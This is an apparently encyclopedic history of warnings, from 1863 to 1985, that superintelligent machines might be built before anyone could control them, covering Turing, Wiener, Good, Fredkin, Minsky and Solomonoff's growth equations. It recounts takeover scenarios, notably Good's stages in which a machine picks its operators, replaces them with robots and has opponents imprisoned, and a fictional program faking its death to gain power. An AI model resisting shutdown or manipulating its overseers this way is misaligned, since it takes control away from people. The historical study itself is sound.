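# Early warnings that superintelligent machines would be built before anyone could control them

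## What the concern is, and its origins before 1970

Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a small number of mathematicians, engineers and novelists have thought that people might one day build a machine with such a mind. Some of them have worried that work on making machines more capable would advance faster than work on controlling them, so people would build such a machine before they knew how to control it.

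Control here means any method people use to keep a machine's behavior within what they intend. Some methods limit what the machine can do. The main example is containment, which restricts the machine's contact with the world, say by denying it a network connection. Other methods give the machine aims that match what people want, which researchers now call alignment. The early authors had no settled word for this and wrote of a machine's "motivation," its "aim" or its docility.

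### Three separate claims

Discussions of the subject often combine three claims: that machines could surpass people in intellect, that such machines could be hard to control, and that they will arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them. Only the third concerns timing, and it does not follow from the other two. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and very hard to control may still see no cause for hurry if they expect it to be centuries away, with enough time to solve the problem. A person could also think control only moderately difficult and be alarmed because capable machines are a few years away and hardly anyone is working on the problem. The order depends on how quickly people learn to build such machines compared with how quickly they learn to control them, and writers in the 1950s and 1960s had almost no data on either.

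An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine ability that would follow once machines could design better machines. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would give people years to study machines of nearly human ability and learn from mistakes, while in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever means of control they had already prepared. Philosophers use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, either of which would leave no chance to try again.

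Fear of the machines themselves is older than the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would "in the course of ages" hold supremacy over the world and urged people to destroy every one of them. This was an early call for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a line of work because its products are too dangerous. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill all but one member of the human race. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), the trouble comes from machines that perfectly obey a flawed order to guard people from harm. They interfere with every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists.

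In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level, each one can build others more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive." Von Neumann was describing a property of self-reproducing systems and gave no warning about it, but later authors would worry about a similar mechanism.

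### Turing on machines taking control

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork of computing, raised the matter twice on BBC radio in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May, Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. He said they might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments," but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect with the chance that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which can't be ruled out but doesn't worry people because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would "almost certainly be within the next millennium."

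Turing (1951) went further in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on the BBC discussion program *The '51 Society*. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers." The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

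How seriously Turing meant this is debatable. Gonçalves (2023), who quotes both talks at length in *Irony with a Point*, reads them as satire of intellectuals who feared for their standing and whom the machines would turn into ordinary people. On this reading, Turing was hoping for a different society as much as warning of a danger, though Gonçalves also thinks he sincerely believed that such machines were possible. Turing's colleague Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, took the project seriously enough to oppose it in public. In a 1949 lecture, he had complained that the idea of thinking like machines suited political dogmas hostile to human happiness and wore away religious belief. He objected to the philosophy and its social effects, but did not discuss whether anyone could restrain the machines.

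Turing clearly believed that machines could surpass people. His two talks differ on whether people could control them. In one, switching off the power may work, while in the other the machines end up in charge. He did not say whether such machines would arrive before the means of controlling them, and a horizon of up to a thousand years gives no particular reason to expect that they would.

### Wiener and Samuel on machines too fast to correct

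An argument in which timing matters came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener drafted an essay for The New York Times in 1949 warning that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to ask. The newspaper never ran it. Ten years later, on 27 December 1959, he gave a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and the journal *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

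Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people might understand a machine too late to correct it. He was disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction. He granted that people could, sooner or later, understand the elements of any machine's behavior, but this might happen long after the machine had finished its task. Human criticism of the machine, though possible in theory, would then be useless in practice, just as seeing a wall doesn't help a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting it.

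The argument does not depend on superintelligence. Wiener said that machines could outdo people at tasks through speed and precision without being more intelligent, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thought for a long time. His evidence was a checkers program at IBM. The basic version of such a machine gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces lost or mobility, and played the move with the highest total. The learning version also periodically reviewed its past games to work out which weighting would have best fitted the ones it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that this kind of programming leaves the designer without any effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions.

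Wiener then explained why a power switch is not enough. People rely on feedback to act, and someone without information about what is happening is as helpless as someone without strength. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position and so cannot stand. Similarly, the operators of a very fast machine may hold the switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

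If nobody can intervene in time, the outcome depends on the instructions given at the start. Wiener wrote that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." He worried most about a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. No one could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, as slaveholders had wanted slaves to be, and that these two demands were incompatible.

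Wiener wrote that, to ward off disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu," at an equal pace, with the machines' performance. This requirement ties his argument to the question of whether the machines or the ability to control them would come first. He thought the learning machines of his day already failed to meet it. He gave no date and did not propose halting the work, but he closed by rejecting the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better things will be.

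Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the leading checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie." He argued that it does not work by magic, has no will of its own and, barring the odd malfunction, puts out nothing that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by following the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, in Samuel's view, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

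Samuel's point about will is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a machine rebelling out of ambition, and Wiener's talk of slaves and masters invited it, but it does less damage to the rest of the argument. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner because it follows his instructions faithfully and he notices too late that they were poor. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions covers the steps that Wiener thought no one could follow at the machine's speed. Both men agreed, in effect, that whatever goes wrong begins with people, which reassured Samuel and worried Wiener.

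In February 1964, an interviewer for *U.S. News & World Report* asked Wiener about the prediction that people would build machines smarter than themselves. In the published article, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he replied that if the man isn't smarter than the machine, that is just too bad, but it would be suicide and not assassination. He doubted that machines would learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He was also pessimistic about going back, because he thought the knowledge of how to build computers was irreversible, like the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he added that people had held back advances before, and that nobody who makes a new weapon has to use it at once. The same article quoted Robert Fano, director of a large computing project at MIT, who compared stopping computer technology to stopping a river on its way to the sea and said that one could only build dams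 and waterworks to direct the flow.

Two decades later Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified." Computers had done a great deal of good by then. But Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he thought them far less complex than the brain, and that new chips had since narrowed the gap. Twenty years without disaster is decent evidence about the machines of that period, but weaker evidence about the faster, harder-to-follow machines Wiener had in mind.

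### Good and the last invention

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, brought the idea of an intelligence explosion into the discussion. The two had talked there about intelligent machines, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Good returned to the subject several times between 1959 and 1965, and his account of who would solve the control problem changed during those years.

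Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is mainly about the perceptron, a learning device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modeled on nerve cells. The text comes from a lecture that Good gave at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. Early on, Good observed that people might imitate intelligence before they understood it, because they might copy the structure of the brain without understanding how it works.

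Good describes the explosion on page 17 of the lecture, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces. He said that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether the result was utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings." In later terms this is a call for alignment, but Good offered no method for it.

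In 1962, Good described how engineers might build a machine that could design another in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a collection of speculative essays he helped edit. He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably reach the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton or better. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science."

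His guess for all this, "for what it is worth," was 1978. He allowed that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would still be "fantastically useful" for tasks such as information retrieval. But he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

Good hardly treated control as a technical problem in the chapter. He wrote that machines, if properly "motivated," could offer useful political and economic advice, and would need to do so to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause. To the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had them, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain after all. His safeguard was political: sooner or later there should be only one such "oracle," under the control of the United Nations,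 since otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He did not consider what the United Nations would do if the oracle disobeyed. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably hold a summit and decide to join into one, which he cheerfully described as a possible route to world government.

The best-known statement is from 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, worked up talks from 1962 and 1963 into a long paper, most of it about memory, meaning and the brain. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." An ultraintelligent machine, he went on, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The argument that follows is short:

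1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people will ever have to make, with one proviso: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

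It follows almost directly from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine that it could design better machines. Good wrote that the resulting intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but the definition doesn't establish how far the improvement would go, or how fast and expensive each round of redesign would be. He did respond to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely average artificial mind would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

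Good never argues at length in the paper that survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely," and that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves caused. Barrat connects the claim about survival with the Cold War and with Good's memory of Bletchley Park, where computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal enemy. The claim is an early version of the argument for building such machines without delay because people face threats they may not be clever enough to handle alone.

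Good half-jokingly suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world one estimate had put at 100,000 million pounds. But he noted that "the sign is uncertain," meaning that the machine's value could be negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He was now less exact about timing than in 1962. According to the quotation site organism.earth, he thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine.

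### The docility proviso

Barrat remarks that authors who quote the "last invention" sentence usually cut it off before the proviso. The proviso is the most revealing part because under it people deliberately build an ultraintelligent machine before working out how to control it, and the machine then explains how. This leaves most of the work on control to the machine itself.

This seems circular, because the docility Good wanted, a readiness to give honest and useful advice about the machine's own restraint, is already a large part of what control is supposed to achieve. A machine without it might keep quiet or give advice that served some other end, and people whom it far surpassed would have trouble telling good advice from bad. To make a machine docile, its builders would already have to have solved much of the problem. Good did not say how they would do that. The closest the paper comes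 to a method is his expectation that a large artificial neural network would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and that its instruction "will resemble that of a child." The instructors would not need to know much about how the network represented meaning, but instruction of this kind does not always make children docile.

One can defend Good by separating two degrees of control. Careful training might well make one closely watched machine modestly docile, which could be enough to get helpful advice from it. That advice could then supply the stronger control that later machines would require. The plan is coherent, but people would need time between the steps to ask for advice, check it and apply it, and the intelligence explosion Good predicted could leave them too little. The docility would also have to carry over from one generation of machines to the next. Good expected ultraintelligent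 machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good kept returning to the subject, and in 1970 he called for an association to consider the implications and safeguards. By then, other authors had suggested that rivalry between nations might keep anyone from waiting for safeguards. The novel *Colossus* (1966), by D. F. Jones, imagined the two superpowers racing to build superintelligent computers until one of the machines took control of the planet. In the same year an author named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, argued that a nation that restricts the information it gives such a machine will get poor advice, but one that lifts the restrictions has in effect handed the country over to the machine. Cade expected that any nation that did so would come to dominate the others, so sooner or later one would try. Good had imagined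 a summit of machines ending in a friendly merger, but Cade foresaw a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

Good himself came round to a view of this kind, though he never announced it. In 1998, when he was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and requested a biography for the ceremony. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, placed it in the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction." He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, not because of how the machines would work, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." After Good's death in 2009, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who published the relevant lines. The only evidence for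 Good's change of mind is that document and Pendleton's recollection.

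## First calls to prepare safeguards, 1970 to 1984

In 1965, Good had left it to the ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to keep it under control. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he asked people to start on the problem themselves. The article, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies* (Good, 1970), mostly surveyed what computers had done and might do next. It sorted them into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries. Good also repeated his view that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

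In the passage, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, Good granted that the chance of having such a machine soon might be small, but he thought the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad, that it is not too ..." to consider it. He said he raised the matter mainly because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed that someone start an association to consider it.

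Good's argument depends more on the stakes than on when the machine would arrive. Discussing safeguards takes little effort, and the loss could be very large if the machine arrived before anyone had thought about them, so even a modest probability justifies the discussion. A reader who found Good's forecasts wild could still accept this. A more drastic step, such as halting research, would require a better estimate of the probability, but Good did not ask for such a step.

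Good's 1980 deadline for the discussion also fitted his forecast. Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Good now expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. That range begins in 1984, which would have left at least four years to act on the discussion.

### Why cutting the power might not work

Some people thought it would be enough to stand ready to switch off the machine's power. Wiener had doubted that the operators would know in time when to do it. Good's objection was that the machine could influence who the operators were. He imagined this happening in stages:

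1. The machine recommends the appointment of its own operators and suggests paying them well. It selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces these operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
3. It arranges for people to ridicule its opponents, the neo-Luddites, as "Ludditeniks."
4. If necessary, it later has the authorities imprison or execute them.

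The machine can complete the first stage without force, by giving advice that people find sensible. This is awkward for Good's 1965 plan, which relied on the machine's advice. The story assumes that the machine already has some reason to stay switched on, and that nobody in authority objects while the changes can still be reversed. A rule against letting the machine advise on its own staffing would block the first stage as Good described it, though a machine much cleverer than its owners might find another way. Good concluded that people must, if they can, watch the machines' motives as carefully as they should watch those of politicians. He still offered no method for shaping those motives.

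He also thought some outcomes would be worse than a takeover. If people died out, he wrote, the society of machines might continue in a complex and interesting way, but with nobody there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, it would be "a zombie world," to which he assigned a utility of zero. He thought societies in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury had negative utility, so a zombie world would be preferable to them. This comparison does not justify losing a society in which most lives go well.

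Nobody seems to have taken up the proposal for an association. The article was briefly famous because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing, but apparently no one cited it for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

### The meeting on Lake Como in 1972

AI researchers discussed the subject in June 1972, two years after Good's article, at a meeting of ten men at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in London and New York in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. The organizer, Donald Michie, ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park. He chose Good's 1965 paper as one of the texts for the meeting. In a questionnaire given on the first day and again on the last, he asked the participants how many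 years away machines of roughly adult human intelligence were, and whether the risk of an eventual "take-over" was significant.

Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the topics. His list of dangers includes "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems," which is close to Wiener's worry, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence." The group proposed dealing with loss of control through more research on programs that could understand other programs. They all signed a statement that work on computers and automation was already having important social consequences, but it called for no action because machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

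John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, thought it was "too early to speculate." Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only panel member from outside the field, also doubted the time was right. Powell calls such claims disingenuous, since the group had just spent several days speculating, and thinks money was part of the motive. The mathematician James Lighthill had written a report for the British government that would soon steer funds away from Michie's kind of research. Michie had first planned to discuss "possible threats to man" and the researchers' own responsibility, but by the time the group met, the topic was "social implications," good as well as bad. The timing fits Powell's explanation, but she leaves open how far each participant was protecting his funding and how far he sincerely trusted research to solve the problems it created.

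The researchers had a better case for delay than Powell allows. As she points out, the field later largely replaced the rule-based symbolic methods of the 1970s with neural networks. Safeguards designed for the programs of 1972 might have been little use for later systems. But Good had asked only for discussion, and the group's worries about incomprehensible programs and international rivalry did not depend on any particular kind of program. Michie wanted to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

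### Fredkin's case against waiting

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a much more urgent warning in an interview for Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI. He said a five-dollar machine was now better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved about once a year. He expected that a paper boy would one day be able to save up for a machine suitable for developing AI in a month. He called the need for a government-funded laboratory "only a temporary phase," after which some genius might develop AI alone and in private. Governments could not prevent this by licensing computers, he said, because licensing had never been practical. The only ban he thought might work was to make any use of electricity a capital offense, worldwide and without warning.

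Fredkin also expected extremely fast progress once machines became intelligent. They would do in "a matter of hours" what had taken human society tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the danger was that the Stanford AI Lab, rather than the United States, might take over the world. To illustrate the speed, he imagined two machines, Sam and George, talking over a very fast link. If a visitor asked Sam what they were talking about, then before the visitor had finished the question, Sam would have said more to George than everyone who ever lived has said. Fredkin expected little conversation between such machines and people. In the memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls him saying that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets.

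Fredkin said he could not persuade anyone else in the field to share this worry. Colleagues got annoyed when he brought it up. Some said he was right, but that mentioning it would be "a great disservice to the world". They told him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligence was coming, but he thought it would be too late by then.

Whether he was right about waiting depends on whether he was right about how quickly machines would improve. If they go from unimpressive to overwhelming in hours, nobody will have time to design safeguards after the danger becomes obvious. If the change takes decades, people can wait for clearer evidence with less risk, and they will know more about the machines when they start designing safeguards.

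Fredkin had a good argument that machines would communicate and calculate quickly, but discovery can also require experiments and new equipment, which fast conversation does not speed up. So he had not shown that the change would take hours. His colleagues' advice was safe only if the change was slow, and they had not shown that it would be. Researchers had the same argument again in the 2000s and 2010s.

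### Whether to stop, or to ask the machine

In the interview, Fredkin rejected two other proposals. One was from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT who wanted to stop some of the research. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum condemned AI researchers for failing to question what their work did to humanity. He thought people should not hand some human functions to computers even if computers could perform them, though superintelligence was not his main concern. In 1972 he had argued in *Science* against relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. His colleagues replied angrily. Michie, despite his interest in the risks, wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy" and said that reason and the growth of knowledge were on balance forces for good.

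Fredkin's reply was more practical. He said that stopping would mean "bringing time to a halt," because someone, somewhere, would carry on. The Russians were working on AI "like crazy," he said, and a mad scientist might be building an AI in the mountains of Ecuador, where only another AI could detect it. He argued that society would therefore need AI to protect itself against AI, and that the only reasonable course was to develop it in a way that promised to be best for everyone.

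This argument is a reasonable objection to a ban that some people would evade. It gives less reason to think careful builders would be safe, since Fredkin also thought it very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner "as your slave." Building such a machine first would help careful builders only if they knew how to control it.

Fredkin reported that McCarthy's idea was to ask an artificial intelligence what to do. McCarthy had written something similar in a speech planned for the Lake Como meeting: with AI, people would understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did at the time. Fredkin objected that McCarthy's idea assumed "the good guys have it first." He did not think pulling the plug would save people from a machine in the wrong hands, or from one with bad motives. He thought a machine that smart could ensure that nobody pulled it, perhaps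 by giving people a few benefits, such as the cure for some disease.

Good suggested a version of McCarthy's idea in 1982, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. While considering how to design an ethical machine, he noted that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution." He wrote that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve those problems.

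The suggestion addresses a real difficulty, since nobody could expect engineers to wait for philosophers to agree. But it is as circular as his docility proviso of 1965, because something would have to keep the machine honest while it worked on the question. Its answers about ethics would also be unusually hard to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof they could not have found, but people have no comparable way to confirm a surprising ethical conclusion.

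### Minsky on careless design

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, was more sympathetic to Fredkin's concern than most. In McCorduck's book, he said "a certain number of people" should be worrying about whether AI would someday be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe, though he mentioned others who said researchers should be solving poverty and famine instead of working on AI. He thought someone who prepared might turn out to be the only person able to help with a disaster decades later. The few specialists he was asking for, like Good's association, would have cost very little.

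Minsky said what he thought could go wrong in an afterword to *True Names*, a story about people who enter a computer network, by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Minsky (1984), in this epilogue to *True Names*, predicted that programming as people knew it would end. Instead of spelling out procedures, people would express their intentions through gestures and examples, and enormous programs able to understand intentions would write the actual code. He saw three risks in this:

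- People who leave the choice of means to a servant expose themselves to accidents, and the more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the exposure. They may not learn until too late that it has misunderstood their goals.
- People deceive themselves about what they want. They suppose that they have clear wishes and merely fail to put them into words, when in fact their wishes are mixed.
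- The "ultimate risk" comes when people design goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. With machines that powerful, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals before people's.

Wiener had already made the first point. The second makes it harder to follow his advice to give a machine only the purpose people really desire, because according to Minsky people may have no single, definite desire. In a revised version of the afterword he wrote, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." A person given three wishes by a genie, he wrote, might well begin by asking what to wish for. He also thought this ambiguity would tempt people to build self-improving machines, to spare themselves the effort of working out what they want.

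All of Minsky's examples came from fiction, including the overprotective robots of *With Folded Hands* and the computer in *Colossus*. These stories illustrate how a machine can do harm while trying to help, but they are not evidence that the slightest accident would be enough. Minsky gave no argument for that claim, and he gave no date.

### Why few people listened

In the early 1970s, many researchers still thought machines of human ability were possible within their own lifetimes or their children's. Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues were more cautious in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), describing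 machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. They asked experts when particular products would appear and whether the uses of those products were desirable.

Confidence fell soon afterward. Partly because of the Lighthill report of 1973, the British government decided to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding around the same time. Programs that had looked impressive on small, simplified problems did not work on larger ones. Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. One collection of forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, though it may omit others.

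Money was scarce for only part of this period. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson later called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes." But much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions on one narrow task and gave researchers little reason to think about superintelligence.

The loss of confidence made Good's probability smaller, but his argument needed only a small one. In 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that AI would take "five to 500 years" and several conceptual breakthroughs. Someone who took that range seriously could have given up on predicting a date and still wanted a few people to prepare in case AI arrived early.

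Researchers also had reasons to keep quiet in public. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and said its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level, again quoting him. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described the field as always on the border of respectability and therefore "on the border of crackpottery." People in that position would not have welcomed a colleague who predicted that machines would overtake civilization in an afternoon. Fredkin's manner may not have helped. *Programmer of the Universe*, Wolfram's fond recollection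 of their forty-year acquaintance, describes Fredkin's "somewhat-outlandish conclusions" and the showmanship with which he presented them.

Critics outside the field had no reason to call for safeguards against superintelligence, because the best-known of them, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, were arguing that AI research was failing. The public largely agreed. Minsky wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that most people believed computers would never really think, "Not now or ever." Anyone who believed that would have seen no need for safeguards.

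Some warnings did appear in the 1970s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who repeated Good's claim that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. It also lists Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program spreads from computer to computer, improves its own intelligence and fakes its death so that it can gain power in secret.

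McCorduck published Fredkin's warning but did not come to share it. In an excerpt from her memoir, *Panic and Privilege* (2020), she attributed the growing public alarm about AI in the 2010s largely to the fears of privileged white men who had always been the smartest people around. That may explain why some people were alarmed, but it does not show whether their alarm was justified.

In 1984, the year of Minsky's afterword, senior AI researchers held a panel discussion about a different danger, that expectations for AI had risen too high and would end in disaster. McDermott, who chaired it, described deep unease about this among those who had been in the field for more than a few years. He urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

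## Forecasts and plans of the late 1980s

In 1985, a year after McDermott's panel worried that people expected too much of AI, Ray Solomonoff published a timetable that ended with machines many times more capable than the whole computer science profession. He had worked since the early 1950s on mechanizing inductive inference, which means drawing general conclusions from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wrote equations for the intelligence explosion that Good had described in words, and calculated how long it would take.

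### Solomonoff's timetable

He divided the development of AI into lettered milestones, of which the field had reached only the first.

| Milestone | What it consists of | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group, where the modern phase of AI began | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the invention of new concepts | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
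| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community | About 10 years after E |
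| G | A machine with many times the capacity of that community | About 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means three, the more likely figures put Milestone G between 2016 and 2044. Most of that range comes from Milestone B, which Solomonoff considered the bottleneck. He complained that too few people were working on general theory and that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from it. Self-improvement had also proved difficult. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields, but he had not managed to make it devise good rules of thumb for itself.

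Solomonoff argued that after Milestone E, training a very intelligent machine would be expensive, but its owners could copy its memory into a second machine for very little. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing. Ten thousand copies of a machine as able as one of them would therefore roughly match the whole community, and could help design cheaper computers, on which people could run still more copies.

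### The equations

The model tracks the size of the computer science community, *c*, which includes both people and machines, and the computing power that a dollar buys, *x*. Both equal 1 at the start, and time, *t*, is measured in years. The constant *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal in capacity to the whole human community.

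The first equation makes the community grow at a rate equal to the spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

dc/dt = Rx

The second makes the proportional improvement in computing depend on how many researchers are working on it:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff chose *A* to fit the trend of his time. He thought the computing power a dollar bought doubled every four years, so with *c* fixed at 1, *A* must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. If the community doubles in size, the doubling time falls from four years to two.

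The two equations combine into one. The second says that dx/dt = Acx. Dividing this by dc/dt = Rx cancels *x* and leaves dx/dc = (A/R)c. Integrating from the starting point, where both quantities equal 1, gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Because the growth rate in this model rises with the square of the quantity's size, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite time for any positive rate of spending. Under exponential growth, where the rate is proportional to the size itself, the quantity would remain finite at every date.

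Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985, so a community of ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to 100 million dollars, which puts the model's starting point in about 2025. At that starting price, ten million dollars a year would buy a tenth of a community, so *R* is 0.1.

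With that value, the equation becomes approximately dc/dt = 0.0134 + 0.0866c². The time to infinity is the integral of dc/(0.0134 + 0.0866c²) from c = 1 to infinity, which equals arctan(√(0.0134/0.0866)) divided by √(0.0134 × 0.0866). That is about 0.374 divided by 0.034, or 11.0 years. Solomonoff printed 11.11 years, along with 4.62 for *R* = 1 and 21.51 for *R* = 0.01, where direct integration gives 4.52 and 21.38. These small errors don't affect his argument.

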